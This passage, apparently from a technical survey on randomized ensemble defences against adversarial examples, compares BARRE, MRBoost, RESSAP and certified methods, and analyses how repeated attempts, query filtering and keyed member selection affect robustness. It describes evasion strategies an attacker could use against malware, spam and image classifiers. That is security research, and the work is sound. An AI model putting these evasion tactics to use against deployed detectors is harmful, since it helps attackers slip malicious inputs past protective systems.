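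| MobileNetV1 | 48.58% | 48.32% | 49.39% | 48.75% | 49.36% | 49.38% |
| ResNet-18 | 50.72% | 50.51% | 52.15% | 51.57% | 52.15% | 52.13% |

With four members, the two methods are almost equally robust. These are the same ensembles as in the earlier table of compute and clean accuracy, where the randomized ones needed a quarter of the FLOPs but were 0.6 to 1.5 points less accurate on unaltered images.

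The fourfold saving slightly overstates BARRE's advantage. Deterministic MRBoost gains no robustness from its fourth member with MobileNetV1 or ResNet-18, so an operator could leave that member out. BARRE needs its fourth member to match MRBoost's robustness. For these two architectures, the saving at equal robustness is therefore closer to threefold, and BARRE has to store four networks where MRBoost needs three.

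Much of the saving is also available without BARRE. When Dbouk and Shanbhag drew one member at random from a four-member ResNet-18 ensemble trained with MRBoost, robust accuracy was 51.82%, a third of a percentage point below summing all four members' outputs. This worked less well on CIFAR-100, where the later MRBoost members were much weaker than the first and the sampled ResNet-18 ensemble did worse than independent training.

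The comparison with deterministic MRBoost is similar on CIFAR-100. With four members, BARRE's robust accuracy is 0.05 to 0.4 points higher than MRBoost's, depending on the network, and its clean accuracy is 1.2 to 2.2 points lower.

### Whether one attack is fair to both

Differences of a tenth of a point mean little unless the attack is equally strong against both kinds of ensemble. Dbouk and Shanbhag used ARC throughout, with a step size of 2/255 for single models and 8/255 for randomized ensembles. ARC attacks a deterministic ensemble as one summed function but has to combine steps against several members of a randomized ensemble, so it could come closer to the worst case for one than for the other. Dbouk and Shanbhag don't report AutoAttack results, which would provide a check on the deterministic side.

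ARC might miss some adversarial examples against randomized ensembles. The original version attacks equally likely members in a fixed order, and visiting them in random order instead lowered accuracy by a further 0.7 to 1.5 points across nine ensembles. This small change had a larger effect than the differences between BARRE and MRBoost in the table above, so a better attack could still turn the tie into a lead for the deterministic ensembles.

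The ranking of the training methods also depends on the attack. Under PGD on the averaged probabilities, independent training gives higher robust accuracy than BARRE for MobileNetV1 (52.91% against 51.94%) and ResNet-18 (54.49% against 54.07%). Under ARC, BARRE is ahead for both. ARC's figures are lower for every ensemble, and so closer to the true robust accuracy.

BARRE's robustness doesn't appear to come from a flaw in the attack used during training. On CIFAR-10, the BARRE ensembles' accuracy was 1.9 to 2.4 points higher under PGD on the averaged probabilities than under ARC, while the gap for independently trained ensembles was 3.1 to 3.6 points. If BARRE mainly made PGD less effective without making the ensembles more robust, the gap should be larger for the BARRE ensembles.

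### Comparison with a larger single network

An operator with a fixed amount of compute could also choose a different single network. The results from Dbouk and Shanbhag allow this comparison on CIFAR-10, with the same attack and training settings:

| Classifier | FLOPs per query | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five ResNet-20 members, BARRE | 81 million | 76.28% | 47.35% |
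| One MobileNetV1 | 312 million | 79.01% | 46.22% |
| Five MobileNetV1 members, BARRE | 312 million | 79.55% | 49.91% |
| One ResNet-18 | 1.1 billion | 80.96% | 48.72% |

Each randomized ensemble is more robust than a single network that needs three and a half to four times as much compute, but it is less accurate on unaltered images, by 2.7 percentage points for the ResNet-20 ensemble and 1.4 for the MobileNetV1 ensemble. The advantage is clearer at equal compute, where the ensemble of five MobileNetV1 members is both more robust and more accurate on unaltered images than a single MobileNetV1.

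Comparing models at equal memory is a harder test for a randomized ensemble, because it has to store all its members. Zhang and colleagues compared a deterministic MRBoost ensemble of five ResNet-18 networks, with 55.9 million weights in total, with two single models of similar size: five ResNet-18 networks trained together as one model, and a ResNet-152 with 58.2 million weights. Under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10, the MRBoost ensemble reached a robust accuracy of 54.42%, compared with 51.73% for the jointly trained model and 52.32% for ResNet-152.

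Some of that lead may come from the loss function. Zhang and colleagues used ordinary adversarial training for the large models, and their new loss together with its matching attack raised the accuracy of a single ResNet-18 from 50.95% to 51.86%. PGD may also have missed some adversarial perturbations. In the same paper, AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of a wide network trained with the new loss from 55.40% to 52.07%, but Zhang and colleagues did not test the boosted ensembles with AutoAttack.

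Dbouk and Shanbhag report instead that larger single networks, trained adversarially, can match MRBoost's deterministic ensembles in both robustness and compute, which would make boosting unnecessary for an efficient deterministic classifier. The two papers use different networks and attacks, and one compares models matched by number of weights while the other matches them by FLOPs, so comparing their figures doesn't settle the disagreement.

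Neither paper compares a randomized ensemble with a single network that stores the same number of weights. But if a larger network can match deterministic MRBoost, it can also roughly match BARRE, though it would use several times as much compute per query. The case for random selection is therefore strongest on a device with plenty of storage and little compute. If storage is limited, looking for a stronger single network would be better.

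Better training can also improve a single network without adding compute or storage at inference. Zhang and colleagues combined their loss with adversarial weight perturbation, a method that also perturbs the network's weights during training. This raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a wide network on CIFAR-10 from 50.13% to 54.69%. Operators could train the members of a randomized ensemble in the same way, but the ensemble may improve less than its individual members if they also become more alike.

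Storing more members may also weaken privacy. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* studies sets of models that perform about equally well on the same task, and warns that combining such models may make it easier for an attacker to infer whether a particular record was in the training data. The paper also measures how much accuracy an operator regains by switching from an attacked model to another one in the set. This only measures how well attacks transfer between models, which is a poor guide to a randomized ensemble's robustness.

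### An ensemble of feature subsets

RESSAP, the 2026 method that draws several members per query, works on tabular data. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues start from a trained classifier and score each input feature for importance and robustness. Importance is how much accuracy drops when the feature's values are shuffled among the examples. Robustness is high if adding small random noise to the feature hardly changes accuracy. The sum of the two scores is the feature's resilience.

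Each member then trains on the top features in one of these rankings, with random noise added to the training data. Half of the members use the resilience ranking, and the others use importance or robustness. The experiment has ten features and ten members, and the subsets range from one feature to all ten. The system draws about a third of the members for each query and adds their probabilities.

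This design produces less variety than you would expect from the number of members. Subsets taken from the same ranking are nested, so a member with four features uses the same three features as the next smaller member, plus one more. A change to the top feature in a ranking therefore affects every member built from that ranking.

The synthetic test data had 600 examples in two classes, and the attacker tried to make the system accept a malicious input as benign. The attack, multi-line search, probes along several directions and uses binary search to find where the label changes. The starting classifier was a support vector machine (SVM), a standard method that separates two classes with the widest possible margin.

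| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | 94.2% | 100% |
| RESSAP | 96.5% | 32.49% |
| RESSAP without random selection | 96.5% | 35.63% |
| RESSAP without feature selection | 91.7% | 51.45% |
| RESSAP without added noise | 97.2% | 36.80% |

Random selection accounts for little of the 67-point difference in attack success between RESSAP and the SVM, since removing it raises attack success by only 3 points. It has a clearer effect on the number of queries. Attacks needed more queries to fool RESSAP than the SVM in 78.08% of cases, compared with 65.50% without random selection.

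Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues do not describe adapting the attack to random answers. Binary search discards half of the remaining range after each label, so one unrepresentative answer can make it discard the half that contains the boundary. An attacker could make the search more reliable by sending each query several times and using the most common answer, but this would require more queries.

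They acknowledge that they tested only on synthetic data and did not compare RESSAP with other robust methods. They also give no perturbation budget, so their success rates don't correspond to adversarial risk as defined here. The experiment shows that the complete system hinders one unmodified attack, but provides almost no evidence of how well random selection works against an attacker who expects it.

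### Certified guarantees

All the robust accuracies above are upper bounds, whereas a certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no perturbation within the budget can change an answer. Several methods certify ensembles that combine their members' outputs.

*Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (2023) proves that the usual smoothing certificate also holds for an average of several networks. It also analyses ensembles whose members were trained with different methods. Averaging makes the scores vary less under noise, so the most likely label wins more often and the certified radius grows. With two labels and noise of σ = 0.25, raising the winning label's probability from 90% to 95% increases the radius from 0.32 to 0.41. But the system has to run every network on every noisy copy of the input, so it loses the compute savings of random selection.

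*CEAR* combines a smoothing certificate with training that encourages smooth and diverse decision boundaries. A teacher network assigns label probabilities to unaltered images, and the members learn to predict those probabilities from noisy copies. To classify an image, the system adds noise to the members' scores to hinder gradient attacks, then takes a vote. High accuracy under such an attack could mean only that the noise disrupted the search for a perturbation, so the certificate is stronger evidence of robustness.

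*Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (2023) certifies a deterministic mix of a robust classifier and an accurate one, without assuming anything about the robustness of the accurate one. Suppose the mix weights the robust classifier's probabilities by 0.8 and the accurate classifier's by 0.2. Even if the accurate classifier gives a wrong label a probability of 1, the mix is right as long as the robust classifier's probability for the correct label exceeds its probability for any other label by more than 0.25. Proving that this margin holds under every allowed perturbation therefore certifies the mix. If the system instead drew one of the two classifiers at random with the same weights, a certificate for the robust classifier would guarantee a correct answer only 80% of the time.

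In general, when members are certified separately, a randomized ensemble's guaranteed accuracy is the weighted average of their certified accuracies. For example, two equally likely members with certified accuracies of 40% and 38% guarantee 39%. This guarantee can never exceed the best member's certified accuracy, because separate certificates contain no information about whether one perturbation can fool both members. Proving that random selection improves on the best member requires a joint certificate for inputs where each member is vulnerable on its own. Gross and colleagues built a verifier that can check such joint statements, but they ran it only on a few tiny images.

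## What repeated attempts do to the protection

Adversarial risk counts only one attempt per input, but an attacker trying to get a malicious file past a scanner may be able to submit it many times and only has to succeed once. A randomized ensemble draws a new member for each submission, so a file that was rejected once may get through on a later attempt.

### Success over several attempts

If a perturbation fools members with a total sampling probability of p, sending the perturbed input N times succeeds at least once with probability

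1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If a perturbation has a probability p = 0.2 of fooling a randomly chosen member, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 20% with one attempt, 67% with five and 89% with ten. Switching between perturbations doesn't help the attacker, because the draws are independent and the perturbation with the highest p is the best choice every time.

In the earlier example with two equally likely members, the attacker can fool both members at once on 10% of inputs, and only one at a time on another 50%. The risk over N attempts is therefore 0.1 + 0.5 · (1 − 0.5ᴺ):

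| Attempts | Either member alone | Equal random draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 35% |
| 2 | 50% | 47.5% |
| 3 | 50% | 53.8% |
| 5 | 50% | 58.4% |
| Unlimited | 50% | 60% |

From the third attempt on, the ensemble is less robust than either member alone. With unlimited attempts, the attacker succeeds on every input where some perturbation fools at least one member. The share of such inputs, the any-member failure rate, is at least as high as the worst member's risk, which was the upper limit on the ensemble's risk for a single attempt.

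If the system rarely draws a weak member, an attacker who can keep trying is only delayed. In boosted adversarial training, the attacker could fool f₂ on every image, and the system drew f₂ about 10% of the time. On an image where f₁ is robust, the attacker therefore has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts and a 90% chance in 22.

A deterministic ensemble gives the same answer each time it receives the same input, so an attacker gains nothing by resending it. If the ensemble adds its members' scores, its risk can't exceed the rate at which at least one member fails, since fooling the sum requires fooling a member. Against unlimited attempts, a randomized ensemble is therefore never more robust than a deterministic one that adds the same members' scores, even if one member's scores dominate the sum.

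The same reasoning applies to trained ensembles. The BARRE ensemble of five ResNet-20 networks had a robust accuracy of 47.35% against one attempt, but against unlimited attempts it can't exceed 37.01%, the robust accuracy of its fifth member. The deterministic MRBoost ensemble of four such networks would stay at 46.34%.

To calculate accuracy over N attempts, an evaluator needs the expected error for each image separately. Raising the average accuracy to the power N gives the wrong result. The two-member ensemble is right 65% of the time on one attempt, and 0.65³ is 27%, but its accuracy over three attempts is 46% because 40% of inputs are safe however often the attacker tries. An exact evaluation of a randomized ensemble already computes the expected error for each image, so calculating accuracy for any number of attempts requires no new attacks.

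### Fresh noise and reused noise

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that defences should avoid randomness where possible. They consider an attacker, or a group of attackers, who keeps resending the same input, sees only the predicted label each time, and succeeds if the model misclassifies the input at least once. They call this problem the Nag Factor, a term from research on children who keep asking their parents for something until they get it.

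One paper compares a randomized classifier with a deterministic copy that draws its noise once and reuses it. For a given input, both have the same expected accuracy on the first attempt. Further attempts lower the accuracy of the randomized classifier but not that of the copy.

This argument assumes the input stays the same, but an attacker who knows the reused noise can choose a perturbation to suit it. Reusing one draw in a randomized ensemble means always running the same member. In the two-member example, this raises the risk on the first attempt from 35% to 50%, so a fresh draw is still better if the attacker has at most two attempts.

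Lucas and colleagues tested how repeated attempts affect randomized smoothing. They ran the underlying network on 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and calculated from the results how often a majority vote over n copies would be wrong. Smoothing with fresh noise was less robust to repeated attempts than smoothing with reused noise at every n they tried, including the usual 100. Repetition alone was enough to cause errors, since the only change to the test images was the defence's own noise.

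They then ran PGD against two versions of each of three defences, one with fresh noise and one with reused noise. For randomized smoothing, the two versions were about equally robust once the vote included five noisy copies. The results were also nearly identical for a defence that adds noise to an image and then refines it with an energy-based model, a network that scores how plausible an image is.

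The third defence, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Its robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with a single reused noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and cycling through three gave the same accuracy as fresh noise.

Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from removing the noise. The 21 points lost with a single pattern could mean that hidden noise gives real protection, or that PGD works badly when the noise changes between steps. The full recovery with only three patterns points towards the second explanation, since an attacker who knew all three could optimize against them together. The tests covered only noise-based defences, not randomized ensembles.

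Their other objection is that randomness makes a defence harder to evaluate. With a deterministic classifier, an evaluator can pick one to six directions around an image, test a grid of points within the perturbation budget and check whether PGD finds the same errors. Lucas and colleagues tried this on k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence that stronger attacks had already broken. Of the images on which at least one of their searches succeeded, the grid search succeeded on 95% and a single run of PGD on 63%. On an undefended network, the figures were 98% and 92%.

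This objection is weaker for randomized ensembles, because an evaluator can run every member at each grid point and compute the expected error exactly. Lucas and colleagues advise designers to avoid randomness in deployment and evaluation, and to test a deterministic version of any randomized defence.

### When average accuracy is the right measure

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues acknowledge the threat of repeated attempts but study expected accuracy, which they describe as the long-term average performance of a classifier. This is the right measure when each error does separate harm. If a website labels millions of uploaded photographs and each wrong label does a little harm, an error rate of 35% is better than 50%. Resending a photograph doesn't change this, because each new submission has the same chance of error.

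Expected accuracy is also suitable when the attacker gets only one attempt, such as when a bank's scanner reads a cheque once and keeps it. It is misleading for a malware scanner, where one infected file can be enough, or for a face recognition lock that allows unlimited tries.

In some systems, a single altered input gives the attacker many attempts. A vehicle's camera may photograph an altered road sign 30 times as it approaches. If the system randomly draws a member for each frame and the perturbation has a 20% chance of success each time, the chance that at least one frame is misclassified is 99.9%. One misclassified frame matters if the vehicle reacts to single frames. If it uses the most common label across all 30, the result is close to a deterministic vote among the members, and the attacker has to fool members that together hold a large share of the sampling probability.

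### Searching through random answers

A black-box attacker usually searches for a perturbation by sending many different inputs and comparing the answers. Random selection makes these answers inconsistent, which can mislead the search. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, using an ensemble of 50 linear classifiers, each trained on a random half of the features. The system accepted an input with a probability equal to the share of members that classified it as legitimate, which is equivalent to drawing one member at random.

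The attacker sends test inputs, keeps those that the system accepts and generates new attack inputs from them. Against a fixed majority vote, between 93% and nearly 100% of the attack inputs succeeded on the five datasets, which included phishing pages and mouse movements recorded to tell people from bots. Randomizing the answers lowered the success rate by an average of 22.9%.

A second attacker sent each test input five times and kept it only if the system accepted it every time. This raised the success rate by 16.7%, to within 5.1% of the rate against the fixed vote. An input that half the members accept passes this filter only 3% of the time, while one that 99% accept passes 95% of the time. The filter therefore leads the attacker to inputs that fool nearly every member, and random selection offers little protection against those. The attacker could use any input the system accepted,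 so the results don't measure adversarial risk within a perturbation budget.

Repeating each input increases the number of queries an attack needs. With four equally likely members, fooling one more member changes the probability of an answer by 25 percentage points. Telling 50% from 75% with an error rate below 4% takes about 50 repetitions, so a search that needs 1,000 reliable answers would take about 50,000 queries. With more members, fooling each one changes the probability by less, and halving that change roughly quadruples the number of repetitions.

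An attacker can also use the answer frequencies to infer how individual members answer. If the sampling probabilities are 0.55, 0.3 and 0.15, every group of members has a different total probability. An attacker who knows these probabilities and sees the system answer "cat" 70% of the time can infer that the first and third members answer "cat" and the second does not. If the probabilities are equal, the attacker can infer only how many members give each answer.

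If the system returns scores along with the label, the attacker learns much more. Each member always gives the same scores for the same input, so querying that input repeatedly reveals every member's scores. With four equally likely members, this takes about eight queries on average. The attacker can then search for a perturbation that fools several members at once, although the next draw is still unpredictable.

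### Randomizing against reverse engineering

Some attackers use the classifier's answers to build a copy of it and then attack the copy. Vorobeychik and Li (2014) analyse this attack for two labels, malicious and benign, in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*. They prove that if the defender can learn a classifier efficiently from data, the attacker can learn it just as efficiently from the classifier's answers, to any desired precision.

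Random selection makes the copy imperfect. Suppose two members disagree on a share Δ of inputs and the system draws the first with probability p. Even with unlimited data, the attacker's best copy predicts the system's answer wrongly with probability

Δ · min(p, 1 − p)

With an equal draw, two members that disagree on 10% of inputs therefore cause an error of at most 5%. The limit is even lower when the members are accurate. If they misclassify 2% and 3% of inputs, they can disagree on at most 5%, and the attacker's error can't exceed 2.5%.

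Even an attacker with complete copies of both members would make this error, because wherever the members disagree, the answer depends on a random draw that nobody can predict. The formula therefore measures uncertainty about the draw, and the error doesn't mean that the members stay secret.

Vorobeychik and Li tested the idea on the Enron emails with two common spam classifiers, naive Bayes and the SVM. They split the features into two separate sets, trained a member on each, and chose between the two members with equal probability. This made the attacker's copy less accurate, but the effect faded as the defender used more training data, because the members then agreed more often.

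To choose the sampling probabilities, they gave the attacker's copying error a weight of β and the defender's own error a weight of 1 − β. If ε₁ and ε₂ are the error rates of the worse and the better member on unaltered data, an equal draw is best when

βΔ > (1 − β)(ε₁ − ε₂)

When the right-hand side is larger, the defender should use only the better member. This condition has the same form as Dbouk and Shanbhag's two-member theorem, but Δ counts disagreements on ordinary inputs instead of matching-pennies points. Two networks could disagree often and still have the same weaknesses.

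Vorobeychik and Li also considered a targeted attack, in which the attacker uses the copy to pick one input to get past one member. They assumed that this input also gets past the other member with probability 1 − Δ. The defender then always does best by choosing each member with equal probability, whatever their accuracy, and the attack succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2. For Δ = 0.1 this is 95%, and sending the same input three times raises it to 98.75%.

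In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker alters inputs broadly without choosing them individually. The defender should usually run only the better member, because the attack's success hardly depends on which member the system uses. Vorobeychik and Li place spam nearer to this type, and fraudulent emails carefully written for particular recipients nearer to targeted attacks.

### Spam filters and intrusion detectors

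Random selection had already worked in an experiment with a spam filter. In *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2008) used SpamAssassin, which adds up the scores of 619 filtering rules. They trained 100 sets of weights for the rules and selected one at random for the filter to use. The spammer knew all 100 sets and that each was equally likely to be selected.

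The filter missed 0.97% of spam when the messages were unchanged, 19.55% when the spammer knew which weights the filter would use, and 11.21% when that choice was hidden. It marked 0.69% of legitimate emails as spam in all three cases.

In this experiment, the spammer gained 5 units for each message that got through and lost units for every change, in proportion to how much it lowered a rule's score. Hiding the weights worked partly because some changes were no longer worth making. The game allowed only one attempt, but a spammer can alter a message once and send it many times, which would make more of these changes worthwhile.

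Other studies had similar results but tested different attackers. In *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics* (2012), randomly alternating between two spam classifiers with different features was substantially more robust than using one. In *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, Yang (2018) reports that adding randomness to both training and use improved the robustness of random forests, which combine many decision trees, on spam and intrusion data.

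Lisý and colleagues (2014), in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, substantially lowered the expected cost of a single intrusion detector by randomizing its threshold. This helped because their attacker chooses how efficient an attack to attempt, and a random threshold makes the more efficient attacks too risky. The earlier result, that drawing among different thresholds on the same score can't beat the best of them, concerns adversarial risk, which doesn't count this benefit because it treats all perturbations within the budget as equally valuable to the attacker.

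### Limits on attempts

An operator can limit how many attempts anyone may make. In the two-member example, a limit of two keeps the ensemble more robust than either member. To keep the attacker's chance of success at or below 50%, the operator could allow six attempts if each succeeds with probability 0.1, three if the probability is 0.2, and one if it is 0.5.

Limits on attempts work best against attackers who have to search by querying the classifier. *Security Theater* (2018) notes that reverse engineering a classifier requires enough queries, though an attacker who only wants to evade it doesn't need an exact copy. A white-box attacker can prepare the perturbation offline and use every permitted attempt to send it.

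Limits are also hard to enforce. An attacker can spread attempts over many accounts or change a few pixels so that each submission looks new. To count such variants together, the system has to compare every query with earlier ones, which takes storage and computation. A strict limit would also block some honest users, because they resend photographs too.

Sethi and colleagues mention earlier proposals to limit the feedback or give false answers. These measures slow down the search for a perturbation, but they don't stop an attacker who already has one and can keep sending it without seeing the answers.

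### Selection with a secret key

If the defender uses a secret key to compute the member's index from the input, an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting the same file, because it always reaches the same member.

But changing a single colour value by one step gives a different input and, with a good keyed function, an independent draw of the member. This change rarely affects which members the perturbation fools. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the attacker can try thousands of one-step variants and far more combinations. The chance that at least one of N variants succeeds is again close to 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

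The operator could round the colour values before applying the key, so that most small changes leave the index the same. Suppose values are rounded into blocks of 16 consecutive levels. About one value in eight, or around 380 in a typical image, is then a single step from the next block, and moving any one of them across redraws the member. Coarser blocks leave fewer such values, but an attacker who can change each value by up to 8 steps can still move many others across a boundary.

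Keyed selection can also make a successful perturbation more useful to an attacker. With p = 0.2 and a fresh draw each time, 100 successes take about 500 attempts. With keyed selection, the attacker needs about five attempts to find a variant that works, and that variant then works every time, so 100 successes take about 104 attempts. The attacker can also pass the working file on to others. If the operator discovers and blocks that exact file, the attacker can find a new variant in about five more attempts.
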